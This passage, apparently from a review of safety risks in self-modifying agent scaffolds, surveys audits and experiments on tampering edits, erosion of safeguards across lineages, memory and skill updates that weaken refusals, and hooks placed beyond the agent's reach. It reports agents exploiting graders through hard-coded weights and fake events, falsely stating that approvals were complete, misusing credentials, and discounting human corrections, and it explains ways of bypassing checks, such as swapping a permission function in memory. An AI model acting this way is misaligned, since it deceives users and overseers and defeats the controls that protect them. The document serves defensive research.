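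When Wang and colleagues pointed to specific lines and asked whether those lines were tampering, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4% of the time. Finding the bad lines in a whole change was harder. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted bad edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. GPT 5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, but the whole test cost about $8 with Luna, compared with $244 with Sol. The researchers chose Luna to audit the real runs.

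Luna was worse at identifying what was wrong with a bad edit than at finding one. It identified the right function for 40.2% of the planted bad edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, with missed edits counted as errors. It identified the right obligation for about three in five of the edits it found.

### What the auditor flagged in real runs

The audit covered only the main runs from the original papers, which leaves out side experiments like the one that produced node 114.

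| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues included ScientistOne, an automated research system, as a boundary case. It does not evolve its own scaffold, but its agents edit task workspaces and shared settings.

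The false-alarm rate of 6.3% can't be compared directly with these numbers, because it applies to each planted harmless edit, whereas the table counts whole iterations, which can contain many edits. If a change consisted of 15 harmless edits and Luna wrongly flagged each independently with a probability of 6.3%, it would flag at least one edit in 62% of such changes, which is almost the DGM's rate, even though none of them involved tampering.

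The real false-alarm rate per edit is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits were made to look like tampering and most ordinary edits don't. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted bad edits, so it may have missed real ones too. Wang and colleagues checked only a sample of Luna's output by hand, so the cases in the table are suspected, and it is uncertain what share of them a careful review would confirm.

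The systems are difficult to compare for a similar reason. AFlow edits a workflow, while DGM can edit any file in the agent's codebase, so a typical AFlow edit may contain less code that Luna could flag.

### How close a finding comes to a lost safety hook

Deleting a permission check would most naturally violate the obligation on authorization and access boundaries. Removing a file's protection falls under protected artifact and state integrity, at least once the file changes. If a scaffold must run a fixed set of checks, dropping one violates required-set completeness. A damaged log would usually appear as a recording failure.

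The DGM has the most findings of this last kind. About 30% of its 166 findings, or roughly 50 edits, concern recording. By obligation, 27% concern representational fidelity and 22% concern completeness. These categories would include a log that no longer records forbidden commands, but also a results file that lacks one field.

In the other systems, the most common findings are less related to safety hooks. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concern evaluation and half concern breaches of procedural integrity, while almost half of AFlow's findings concern provenance. Such edits can make a score untrustworthy without making the agent more dangerous to its users. These shares are rough because Luna often named the wrong category in the test.

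The DGM's starting agent also had almost no safety hooks. The DGM's runs relied on a sandbox and a time limit for each execution, and the agents could not modify the host computer. The audit therefore can't measure how often a search deletes a permission check from an agent that has one. Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents their search generated. This is compatible with a 63.1% tampering rate, because a change can count as tampering without being harmful or malicious.

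### Why an early change stays

To measure persistence, Wang and colleagues took the best agent at each iteration, traced its ancestors and counted the findings still active in it. By the end, the best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the DGM. Some of these dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. Runs of 20 iterations or fewer accumulated few findings, and some of AFlow's final agents had none. The released ADAS files don't contain enough information to reconstruct the lineages.

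Copying explains much of this. A DGM child starts with all of its parent's code and changes one part, so an early edit stays until a later one undoes it, even if the early edit doesn't improve the score. If each later edit had a 2% chance of undoing it, the early edit would have a 55% chance of surviving 30 more edits.

Later edits can also make the old code harder to restore. Suppose an early version replaces the command tool with a faster one that lacks the `rm -rf` check, and its descendants add automatic retries and shorter output that depend on the new tool. Putting the old tool back would break these features and lower the score. An engineer could add the check to the new tool instead, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

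A single ancestor that loses a hook can also pass that loss on to many descendants. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, Zhang and colleagues identify node 24 as a key innovation that many later agents built on. Any hook missing from node 24 would probably be missing from those agents too.

The counts don't show that selection favoured tampering. The DGM had 1.18 findings per iteration, so a lineage of three average edits would carry about 3.5 findings if later edits removed none. For HyperAgents, five or six edits would be enough. Evidence of selection would require comparing the ancestors of successful agents with the rest of the archive, for instance to see whether flagged versions had more descendants than unflagged versions with similar scores. False alarms accumulate along a lineage just as real tampering does, so a long-lasting finding is no more likely to be correct.

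### Whether small losses escape review

Lin and colleagues argue that a lineage can lose its safeguards even if somebody reviews every change, a process they call "gradual blueprint erosion". Each generation weakens a safeguard by an amount the reviewer tolerates, so no version looks alarming next to its parent, though it may have no recognizable safeguard left when compared with its ancestor ten generations back.

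If a safeguard loses a share d of its strength in each generation, the share left after n generations is

$$s_n=(1-d)^n$$

At a loss of 5% per generation, 60% of the strength remains after 10 generations and 13% after 40. A reviewer who compares each version with its parent and accepts any loss below 10% would approve all 40 changes, even though the total loss from the starting scaffold passes 10% in the third generation.

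Small steps also take many attempts to detect. Suppose a safeguard's strength, the share of forbidden actions it stops, falls from 95% to about 90% between a parent and its child. A tester would need roughly 370 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level. The loss over ten generations is much easier to detect. If the starting scaffold stopped every forbidden action, there would be a 92% chance that the tenth-generation version let through at least one of five attempts.

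The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a constant rate of loss, and the 1% per generation in Lin and colleagues' own example is also an assumption. A code check that denies `rm -rf` usually works fully until an edit removes it or opens a way around it. Gradual loss is more plausible for written rules, which a model can loosen a little at a time, and for large collections of checks that disappear one by one. Lin and colleagues cite the DGM paper among their sources for this threat, but its main runs measured coding scores, not the strength of safeguards. They also cite research in which safety collapses suddenly after a threshold rather than declining steadily.

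The closest direct evidence comes from AppWorld, where So and colleagues saw lineages lose protection even though no single masked deletion looked dangerous. But the researchers planted the deletions themselves, and each one removed a whole safeguard instead of weakening it slightly.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let personal assistants revise their own instructions, memory procedures or skills during ordinary tasks, then gave them safety tests with further updates switched off. In one example, an assistant adopted a rule that was useful for an earlier task and later disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need. A paired assistant that had not updated itself kept the information private. One of the benchmark's four types of harm is "guardrail erosion", in which an agent becomes willing to act under weaker conditions for authorization, confirmation or safety.

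These failures show that an inherited update can cause harm without an attacker. They don't show how often this happens, because Das and colleagues searched for failures. The researchers kept only safety tests that the unmodified agent passed, then revised each test up to five times to find a version that the updated agent failed. Each sequence also has only five tasks in which the agent can update itself, too few to test for slow erosion over dozens of generations.

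In another experiment, described in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store experience from harmless tasks and attacked them after every 20 steps. The share of successful attacks rose sharply early on and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. A reviewer would catch such an early jump more easily than a steady loss of 5%. However, these agents accumulated memories and did not rewrite their scaffold code.

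*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, concludes that existing research does not establish how often agents drift towards unsafe behaviour without an attacker. A proper test would need a stream of ordinary updates, the same safety tests throughout, and records of both the updates the loop kept and those it rejected. Without records of the rejected updates, researchers can't tell whether selection favoured unsafe updates or the proposer rarely generated safe ones.

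### Reviewing and rolling back a lineage

Lin and colleagues recommend checking safety across generations and keeping a verifiable record of every change. An engineer can run the same safety tests on the starting scaffold and the current version, and search the lineage for the cause if the results differ. If the hook stayed missing once it was lost, the engineer can use binary search, testing the middle of the lineage to see which half contains the loss and then repeating this on that half. This finds the responsible edit among 40 generations in about six tests.

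With an archive like the DGM's, the engineer can then go back to an ancestor with the hook intact, losing the improvements made since, or copy the hook into the current best version and test whether it still works there. The loop may also return to such an ancestor, but only by chance, because it samples parents without checking for hooks.

Repairing one version leaves related versions unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that investigators should roll back every descendant they can find, and record the lineage before deleting anything so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence. They cite an attack experiment, SkillJack, in which agents turned malicious records into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks that worked through these skills still succeeded. Of the 12 groups of benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compare, none directly tests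 rollback and two test it in part.

A clean test result right after a repair is also weak evidence about later versions. Chen and colleagues propose letting the agent continue to adapt for a fixed number of updates and then repeating the same tests. In a DGM-style archive, this would show whether the search has returned to an unrepaired version. Such versions keep their scores and can still become parents, so for the repair to last, an engineer has to repair them too or make them ineligible for selection.

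## Hooks that stay in place but stop working

Restoring a hook helps only if the hook still works in the surrounding scaffold. A written rule competes with the other instructions the model reads, and a check in code covers only the actions that pass through it. A search can therefore disable a hook without editing it, by changing something else in the scaffold. Rolling back to the last version that contains the hook's text wouldn't help, because the current version still contains it.

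### A rule and a competing instruction

This happened in the three AppWorld runs in which So and colleagues used the optimizer GEPA. GEPA could edit the header of the agent's notes, the template for each note, the password rules and a list of tips. It kept a new version if that version beat its parent on four tasks, and at the end it returned the version with the best result on 27 validation tasks. All three final scaffolds contained the password rules word for word, and none of them led to misuse with DeepSeek.

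However, two of the three scaffolds had a new note template that told the agent to "Use these exact credentials to authenticate" as the note's owner whenever needed. In a trap task the owner is somebody else, so the agent read an instruction to log in as another person next to a rule that forbade it. DeepSeek followed the rule, but the weaker Qwen3-30B sometimes followed the note. It misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one of these scaffolds and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 runs with the starting scaffold.

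The numbers are small. If the edits made no difference, two cases of misuse among 120 runs would both fall in a given group of 40 about 11% of the time, so the scaffold with two cases is weak evidence by itself. Chance is a poor explanation for five cases, although they came from only three tasks. One of the two scaffolds had also gained 3,000 characters of efficiency tips, so the template may not be the only cause of misuse there. So and colleagues treat the runs as a case study, not an estimate.

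The edits didn't produce lasting performance gains either. GEPA reported validation gains of up to 22 points, but the final scaffolds solved 35 to 45% of fresh tasks, compared with 40% for the starting scaffold.

These scaffolds pass a check for deleted safeguards. The model that judged the edits marked every safeguard as intact, and the margin counts only labelled safeguards, all of which were still present. As with a masked deletion, the other rules compensated for the change as long as DeepSeek was the model.

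Das and colleagues found the same kind of competition in SEABench, their benchmark of personal assistants that update themselves. The assistants started with a safety header in their instructions and later added rules, often with words such as "always" or "default". These specific rules often took priority over the header. In one case, Kimi K2.5 wrote that "Approval needed" should lead it to assume the usual delegation limits. A user then asked for a status e-mail about a vendor whose record was still pending. The assistant produced a detailed packet stating that the internal approvals were complete and that finance and legal had cleared the case.

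SEABench has 48 task sequences with five safety tests each, or 720 tests across three models. The assistants that had updated themselves failed 316 of them (43.9%). The paired assistants without updates failed none, because the search for failures kept only tests that the unchanged assistant passed.

The comparison is fairer if it includes every version of a test that the search tried. Over 3,435 attempts each, the updated assistants failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). But the search also steered these versions towards failures of the updated assistant alone, so even this 8-point gap is biased. Some of the published tests also encourage the learned behaviour, for example through a request to apply the assistant's "standing preference" from earlier tasks. SEABench is good evidence that a harmless-looking update can override a safety instruction, but neither set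 of figures shows how often assistants fail in everyday use.

### New paths around a safeguard

A search can also build a path on which the safeguard has less influence. For example, in a study by Shao and colleagues, AFlow evolved a coding workflow that picks one of three answers. The workflow weakened the model's own tendency to refuse, which is a safeguard but not a hook. With Qwen2.5-72B as the model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

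The model didn't have to become any more willing for this to happen. If it refuses 36.3% of the time and the three attempts are independent, all three refuse in

$$0.363^3\approx 0.048$$

or 4.8% of cases. A selector that prefers any real answer to a refusal would therefore bring the refusal rate close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows how a new step can undo a safeguard that works as well as before on each attempt.

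The same arithmetic applies to a written rule. Suppose the model follows a rule with probability p on each attempt and the scaffold makes k attempts. If the selector prefers answers that break the rule, because they are more complete or solve more tasks, the final answer follows the rule with probability

$$p^k$$

With p = 0.95, violations rise from 5% for one attempt to 14% for three and 40% for ten. If the selector prefers answers that follow the rule, the violation rate for three attempts falls to about 0.01%. The effect on safety therefore depends on what the selector rewards. Making several attempts and having a model pick the best was one of the useful changes in the DGM's coding run, so searches will probably find this step. If the attempts act on real accounts instead of drafting text, each one can do harm even if the selector rejects it.

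Shao and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a sentence telling the selection step to pay attention to safety. Refusals rose only from 5.6% to 13.1%, and harmful results fell from 83.1% to 77.5%.

New tools that an agent writes can bypass checks in code. In one of Shao and colleagues' 25 test cases, the agent first gets a harmless request to unpack an archive, and may write a tool for it. The next request uses an archive whose stored file paths can point outside the target folder. A tool that does not check these paths will write each file wherever its path points. Anthropic's protected-files script would not stop this, because the agent uses neither of the tools that the script checks. In slightly more than half of the cases that ended unsafely, the new tool itself was vulnerable.

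In SEABench, updates to tools and skills led to failures in 55.8% of the safety tests, compared with 38.8% for updates to instructions and 37.1% for updates to memory. One assistant wrote a tool that redacted sensitive details only if the caller switched that option on. The redaction code was still in the tool, where a reviewer would find it, but it no longer ran by default.

### Habits from ordinary work

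In many agents, memory is the part of the scaffold that changes most. The agent stores short lessons from past tasks and reads the relevant ones before a new task. The safety rules don't change, but they now share the prompt with a growing collection of examples of how to complete tasks.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* measures how this affects an agent's response to harmful requests. Seven models collected experience only from harmless tasks, and the researchers then tested them on requests they should refuse. To rule out longer prompts as the cause, they also ran five of the models with extra system instructions of the same length in place of the experience. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART, a safety benchmark for agents that use a web browser.

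| Model | Before | With stored experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length had little effect, so the content of the experience must account for most of the rise. The researchers read the cases in which an agent went from safe to unsafe behavior. Most of the retrieved lessons described how to carry out steps and gave the agent no reason to stop. Retrieving more of them at a time made the agent less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

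Some of the increase came from greater competence rather than less caution. In these cases, the agent learned the correct output format from the experience and then completed a harmful task that had previously failed for technical reasons. For GPT-4o, this explained 5% of the cases on BrowserART and 26.5% on a benchmark of household robots, where the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 38.9%. These agents had looked safe partly because they were incompetent, and any search that improves competence would remove that kind of safety.

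Shao and colleagues found a larger drop in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B after it spent three rounds summarizing its own work on SWE-bench tasks. With the summaries in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, compared with 99.4% without them. The share of requests that led to harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers added a note that the summaries were "for reference only", the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%.

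The change can also be abrupt. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues tested an agent after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable for 50 conversations and had collapsed by the 60th. Between those two tests, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and from then on treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. A rule against unjustified refunds could have stayed in the prompt throughout. This is one run with ten test questions, but it illustrates why safety test results may be out of date after a few updates.

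In the BrowserART measurements, mixing examples of refusals into the agent's memory made harmful requests succeed less often, but the agent also began to refuse harmless tasks. Because those refusals lower task success, a loop that scores only task success might then remove the examples.

### When the stored habit is itself harmful

Apart from the stored refusals, the experience described so far came from work that was harmless or looked like normal service. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some past tasks were malicious. The agents in the study save procedures as skills, which are instruction files they can load in later tasks. In one example, a user asks for a script that Git, a program for tracking versions of code, runs automatically. The script sends local settings files to a team server at an outside address, and the user asks the agent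 to save it as the standard convention. Much later, somebody asks only for the standard Git scripts in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the skill and writes a script that sends the settings to that server, whereas the same request is safe without the skill.

A hook that screens requests would have nothing to flag in the later request, because the harmful step entered the scaffold earlier and the agent now treats it as normal procedure.

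Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for evolving skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. In the learning phase, each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious. The researchers then deleted everything except the skill library and gave the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had written unsafe skills, but during the final tasks only 19 loaded one and 15 caused harm. This difference matters to anyone auditing files, because an unsafe skill does no damage if the agent never loads it. The harm rate across the final tasks averaged 13.1%, and fell to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones in the learning phase.

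The 1.5% is compatible with the BrowserART results, where harmless experience clearly reduced safety, because agents with harmless experience received harmful requests on BrowserART but harmless ones here. Together, the results suggest that ordinary experience makes an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request but rarely leads it to do harm unprompted. SEABench doesn't contradict this, since a search produced its failures.

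In an agent called OpenClaw, Mao and colleagues also tried removing the unsafe steps from skills and retiring skills that had led to harm. This cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut completion of those tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A useful procedure and an unsafe step often sit in the same skill, and the repair sometimes removes both. A gentler version kept task completion at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

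In their survey, Chen and colleagues draw a general distinction between evidence that an update was useful and permission to use it more widely. A search loop that ranks scaffolds by score collects only evidence of usefulness.

### Safe edits that are unsafe together

A hook can also fail because two edits, each harmless by itself, together change the situation it applies to. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A rule lets members of an authorized group use the bank accounts stored in memory. One edit to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and another edit adds a bank account to the memory. Neither edit alone gives Bob access to an account. With both, he can use the account, even though the rule hasn't changed and the agent applies it exactly as written.

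To find real cases, the researchers used existing methods to evolve an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with Qwen3-32B as the model and no attacker. They then ran each request with the starting scaffold, with each of two edits alone, and with both edits together. A case qualified only if the starting scaffold was safe and each edit alone was safe and good enough for the task.

| Benchmark | Cases tried | Qualified | Unsafe only with both edits |
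|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The percentages are weak evidence of how common such failures are, and the researchers don't present them as estimates. The 600 AgentDojo cases combine 60 wordings of one refund question with ten pairs of edits, and every pair includes the same new tool. So the 22 failures come from at most ten distinct pairs of edits. On Agent-SafetyBench, one failure more or less would change the rate by 9 percentage points. The lowest percentage comes from the most varied test, which covered ten different agents in fields from law to aerospace. In that test, the new tool gave the agent a consequential power that none of the tasks called for, such as control over a system shutdown.

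Testing every pair of edits would not be enough either. In another 18 cases, each pair among three edits was safe, and the violation appeared only when all three were active. These were 15 of 138 cases on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench.

An acceptance gate normally tests a new edit together with everything the loop has already accepted, so it does run the combination. But the combination causes harm only if a task uses all the parts involved. If no test task asks about bank accounts on Bob's behalf, both edits pass. Testing the combinations deliberately soon becomes expensive. With n stored items in each of three parts of the scaffold, such as memory, prompts and tools, the number of combinations across parts is

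$$3n^2+n^3$$

With ten items in each part, this is 1,300, and one new item adds another 120.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore check combinations while the agent is working. Their monitor records combinations of items that have interacted or plausibly could. When all the items in a recorded combination become active for the same action, it runs a safety check before the action takes effect. Failures fell from 22 to 2, from 2 to 0 and from 19 to 1. A method that retests the whole scaffold after each update left 6, 1 and 5 failures. The monitor checked 20 to 34% of the actions and added about 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. However, its safety check used the benchmarks' own criteria for a violation, which a real system would not have.

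### Testing what a hook does

In the title of the workshop paper *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (Kumar, Talreja and Jha, 2026), "gate" means a safety check, not an acceptance gate. According to So and colleagues, the paper's "semantic floors" require an edited check to behave like a reference version, not just to be present. For the `rm -rf` check, an engineer could run the old and new scripts on the same list of forbidden commands and compare their answers. One call per command is enough because the script is ordinary code. This would reveal an edit that made the script recognize fewer commands.

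It would not reveal a new tool that never calls the script. To catch that, the test has to check whether the agent can produce the forbidden result. The engineer puts a harmless dummy file in a protected folder and has the agent try to delete or overwrite it with every tool that can change files. A list of tools from the starting scaffold is not enough, because it omits any the search has added.

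A written rule's effect depends on the model that reads it, so testing it takes repeated runs. If a model breaks a rule in 5% of runs, as Qwen3-30B did with one of the GEPA scaffolds, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. At 12.5%, the rate for the other scaffold, 23 runs are enough. The same tests found no violations with DeepSeek, so the engineer should run them with each model that will use the scaffold. Semantic floors have the same limit. A masked deletion passes them because the agent still behaves safely with the current model.

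When a test fails, the engineer needs to know which edit is responsible. SEABench compares an updated assistant with an unchanged one, so a failure can be traced only to the updates as a whole. Das and colleagues acknowledge that tracing it to one update would require a comparison with an assistant that lacks only that update. The four-run design from the study of combined edits provides this comparison for pairs of edits. For the GEPA scaffolds, it would mean restoring the original note template while keeping the efficiency tips, then doing the reverse, and counting the misuse each time.

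Reading an agent's reasoning takes fewer resources than staging forbidden actions, but it often misses defects inside tools. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads Kimi K2.5's reasoning before the answer goes out. On held-out examples, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, where the agent tended to write down what it was about to do. It caught only 54.8% of those that came from changed tools and skills, because the agent's plan can look harmless when the harmful step is in the tool's code.

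## Putting hooks where the search cannot edit them

Tests and monitors find a broken hook only after the search has produced it. An engineer can instead move the hook outside the part of the scaffold that the search can edit, so no proposal can delete or reword it. Every scaffold search already keeps some parts fixed, though mostly to protect the measurement rather than the user.

In *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), the search can change only text. In ADAS, introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a model writes one Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with an editable "genome" and a fixed "kernel". The table follows Lin and colleagues' descriptions of AFlow and Gödel Agent.

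| System | The search may change | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Task prompts, the prompts that rewrite them, worked examples | Scoring on training questions, the tournament that picks survivors |
| ADAS | The function that defines the agent | The framework around it, the agent that writes new agents, the scoring |
| AFlow | The workflow code | The tree search over workflows |
| Gödel Agent | Its own code, including the routine that makes changes | The model's weights; Lin and colleagues name no fixed outer loop |
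| DGM | The agent's whole codebase | The archive, the rule for drawing parents, o1's instructions, the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes | The evaluator, task data, model, number of rounds and, in the main runs, the rule for drawing parents |
| HarnessOpt-Bench | Any file in the target agent's scaffold, apart from a few fixed paths | The model, task environments, checking program, hidden test set, budget |
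| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, stored lessons, the procedure for proposing changes | The scorers, hidden data, archive, acceptance gate, budget, limits on edits |

In the DGM and Hyperagents, the search could edit a permission check in the agent's own files. It could also do so in HarnessOpt-Bench, unless the check was on one of the fixed paths.

### When the rule for making changes is editable

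Lin and colleagues argue that a system that can rewrite its own rule for making changes has no safe place for a safety mechanism. They write one round of change as

$$W_{t+1}=A_t(W_t,\phi_t,r_t)$$

where W is the agent's whole design, A the procedure that changes it, φ the score and r the raw feedback from the tasks. Since A is itself part of W, each round can also change how the next round works. Suppose A contains a rule that rejects any edit to the permission check. One edit can remove that rule, and the next edit can then delete the check. The paper's name for this is "optimizer-optimizee collapse", because the system that makes the changes is also the system being changed.

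The problem is less severe if people control the outer loop, the program that scores versions and decides which ones to continue from. That program can contain the rule against editing the permission check and enforce it in every round, however the agent has changed its own procedure.

Lin and colleagues group Promptbreeder and the DGM with Gödel Agent, where they consider the collapse strongest. This overstates the collapse in both. Promptbreeder can rewrite its rewriting prompts but not its tournament, and people wrote the DGM's rule for choosing parents and its instructions for o1. *Hyperagents* describes that fixed instruction step as a bottleneck. An outer loop that people control gives an engineer somewhere to put a hook, but it is not a safeguard by itself, since the DGM's agents could not edit its loop and it still gave node 114 a perfect score.

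Keeping the outer loop fixed may sacrifice little performance. In a side experiment with Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues let the newest agent choose the parents for each round. The average test score on two kinds of task was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for a fixed, human-written rule. With five runs per method, none of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from an editable rule. But people would give up control over parent selection, and a single faulty version could decide where the search goes next.

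An editable acceptance rule can also do damage that is hard to see. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent can keep behaving well while becoming impossible to correct. In their simplest example, a learner receives both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually reduces the weight it gives the corrections to zero. It still does its task well, but further corrections have no effect.

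Something similar could happen in a scaffold search. If the agent controls the acceptance gate and makes it count only solved tasks, the gate may reject an engineer's attempt to restore a deleted permission check, because the check lowers the score. The paper argues for keeping the gate out of the agent's reach, but it is a position paper with a small synthetic study and gives no evidence of how often this would happen.

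### Building a hook outside the agent

The hook has to be a separate program whose files and memory the agent can't access. Making the hook's file read-only is not enough if the hook runs in the same process as the agent's code, because Python code can replace a function in memory while the file on disk stays the same. A scaffold could load the permission check and then swap in a function that always returns "allow".

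The Infinity Machine runs each agent in a new container, a common kind of sandbox, with a read-only system and no network access by default. The kernel's code, the scorers and the login credentials are never inside the container. If a proposed change to the scaffold alters even one byte of a kernel file, the kernel rejects the proposal before testing it.

Every risky action must also pass through the hook, and Anthropic's protected-files script can't ensure that. An engineer can ensure it by removing the agent's direct means of taking such actions and giving them only to the hook.

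HarnessOpt-Bench enforces its limits on language model calls outside the scaffold, where the optimizer, the coding agent that improves the scaffold, cannot edit them. The optimizer's sandbox contains no credentials for model providers. All calls go through a gateway, a separate program that permits only listed models and counts their use. The budget would still apply even if the optimizer deleted every mention of it from the scaffold. Ursekar and colleagues stress that the environment enforces these restrictions, so they don't depend on the optimizer following instructions.

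The same design would work for the `rm -rf` check. The agent's container would have read-only access to the user's files, and a separate service would check each requested path before deleting anything. Any tool the search added later would also have to use that service to delete files.

The agent should not be able to read hidden grades or the answers behind them, because it could then raise its score without doing the work. HarnessOpt-Bench divides its tasks into three sets. For the first set, the optimizer sees the tasks, the results and full records of the runs. For the second, it sees only an overall score. The third set stays hidden, and a server runs it only after the optimizer submits its final version.

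The Infinity Machine also has a public score that the agents see and a private score hidden from them. The private score helps only on tasks with hidden data. If a program can check an answer exactly, both scores come from the same checker, so both are reliable only if the checker is correct.

Finally, the agent must not be able to write to the grader or to the records that the grader uses. The Infinity Machine's kernel scores each solution in a separate sandbox and records the agent's tool calls itself, rather than relying on the agent's report. A record kept outside the scaffold would have stopped node 114's edit from working, because the record would still have shown which tests had really run.

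An outside hook protects users only if it is also present when they run the agent. The gateway and the kernel are part of the search environment, so copying the winning scaffold to another computer leaves them behind. An outside hook can also hide the loss of hooks inside the scaffold. If a separate service blocks every forbidden deletion during the search, removing the scaffold's own check causes no visible harm. This removal is a masked deletion, and it can cause harm once the scaffold runs without the service.

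### Mistakes in an isolated grader

Isolation keeps an agent from changing the grader, but the agent can still exploit the grader's mistakes. In October 2026, Ganesan applied the Infinity Machine to fourteen problems and recorded 104 runs by agents proposing solutions. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within a single iteration.

One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. An agent claimed to have reduced the network to one parameter in two and a half minutes. It had written four of the network's weights into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. In a search for planets, an agent wrote in its notebook that some kinds of event earned unlimited extra credit, and then submitted 240 supposed single events. Neither agent had to read hidden data or alter the scorer.

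Ganesan writes that the private scores were only as reliable as the checking programs behind them, and that two of these programs were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores, so reading those reports is an additional check that takes little effort.

A fixed grader can also be wrong. In a later run without human involvement, an agent wrote the scorer for a task about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort any input. Fewer comparisons are better, but the agent entered the range of scores backwards. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, while the record of 180 scored about 0.45. The kernel's validation, an adversarial audit and an independent check of the result all missed the error. It did no damage because no agent beat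 the record, but the system would have treated a new record as worse. The same mistake in a measure of harm would make the loop select more harmful versions.

The Infinity Machine is better evidence for how to design a boundary than for whether one holds. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape from a sandbox, but didn't check the records systematically. The part of the system that rewrites its own scaffold also hardly ran. The acceptance gate fully tested only one changed version and rejected it because it cost about twice as much to run. All the discoveries came from the original scaffold, so the experiments never tested the boundary against a long line of evolved ones.

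HarnessOpt-Bench has been used far more, with 180 optimization runs in the main comparison alone. Ursekar and colleagues call it "hack-resistant, not hackproof", because repeated feedback can reward strategies that suit one particular evaluation. In 115 of the 162 runs with a score on the second set of tasks, the final version's score on the hidden set was lower than the best score seen during the search. Nobody would have known about this gap without the hidden set, but the data can't show whether it comes from overfitting or from the hidden set being harder.

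### Freezing the safety text

A written rule can't be moved entirely outside the agent, because the model has to read it, but a loop can restore the original wording after every proposal. In four of the AppWorld loops where DeepSeek could rewrite the scaffold freely, So and colleagues used a program to reset the safety text to the parent's version each time. A greedy gate then decided whether to keep the other changes.

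All four final scaffolds still had the original safety text. They solved more of the tasks that had no trap than the final scaffolds from any other group of free-rewriting loops, so the restriction didn't reduce task success. They caused no harm with DeepSeek, and the misuse rate with the weaker Qwen3-30B was 1.9%. However, one of them had gained a tip outside the frozen text that advised against "extra profile/account checks". This conflicted with the frozen text, which still required the agent to check the account after login. The same kind of conflict occurred in the GEPA runs where the password rules survived word for word.

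The other freezing experiment took place in OpsSim with a limit of three steps, where the safeguards lowered task success. So and colleagues froze only the rule to ask the owner before deleting. The search deleted the other safeguards, but all six loops stayed protected, whereas 11 of the 12 greedy loops without freezing had ended unprotected. The frozen rule lowered task success by only 5 percentage points. The drop was probably this small because the agent no longer used steps on the other safeguards and had time to ask.

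This is a good result for a single frozen rule, but it relied on So and colleagues already knowing from earlier measurements that the confirmation rule alone was enough for DeepSeek. With the other safeguards gone, there was little to fall back on if a different model ignored that rule, as Claude Haiku 5.5 sometimes did. Freezing all the safeguards would keep the backups, but at three steps the agent would then fail most of its tickets.

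### Choosing what to fix

Someone has to decide which parts of the scaffold are safety parts. Under Ganesan's rule, anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel. This covers scorers and hidden data, but not a permission check that doesn't affect the grade. An engineer also needs to ask whether losing each part could let the agent harm someone.

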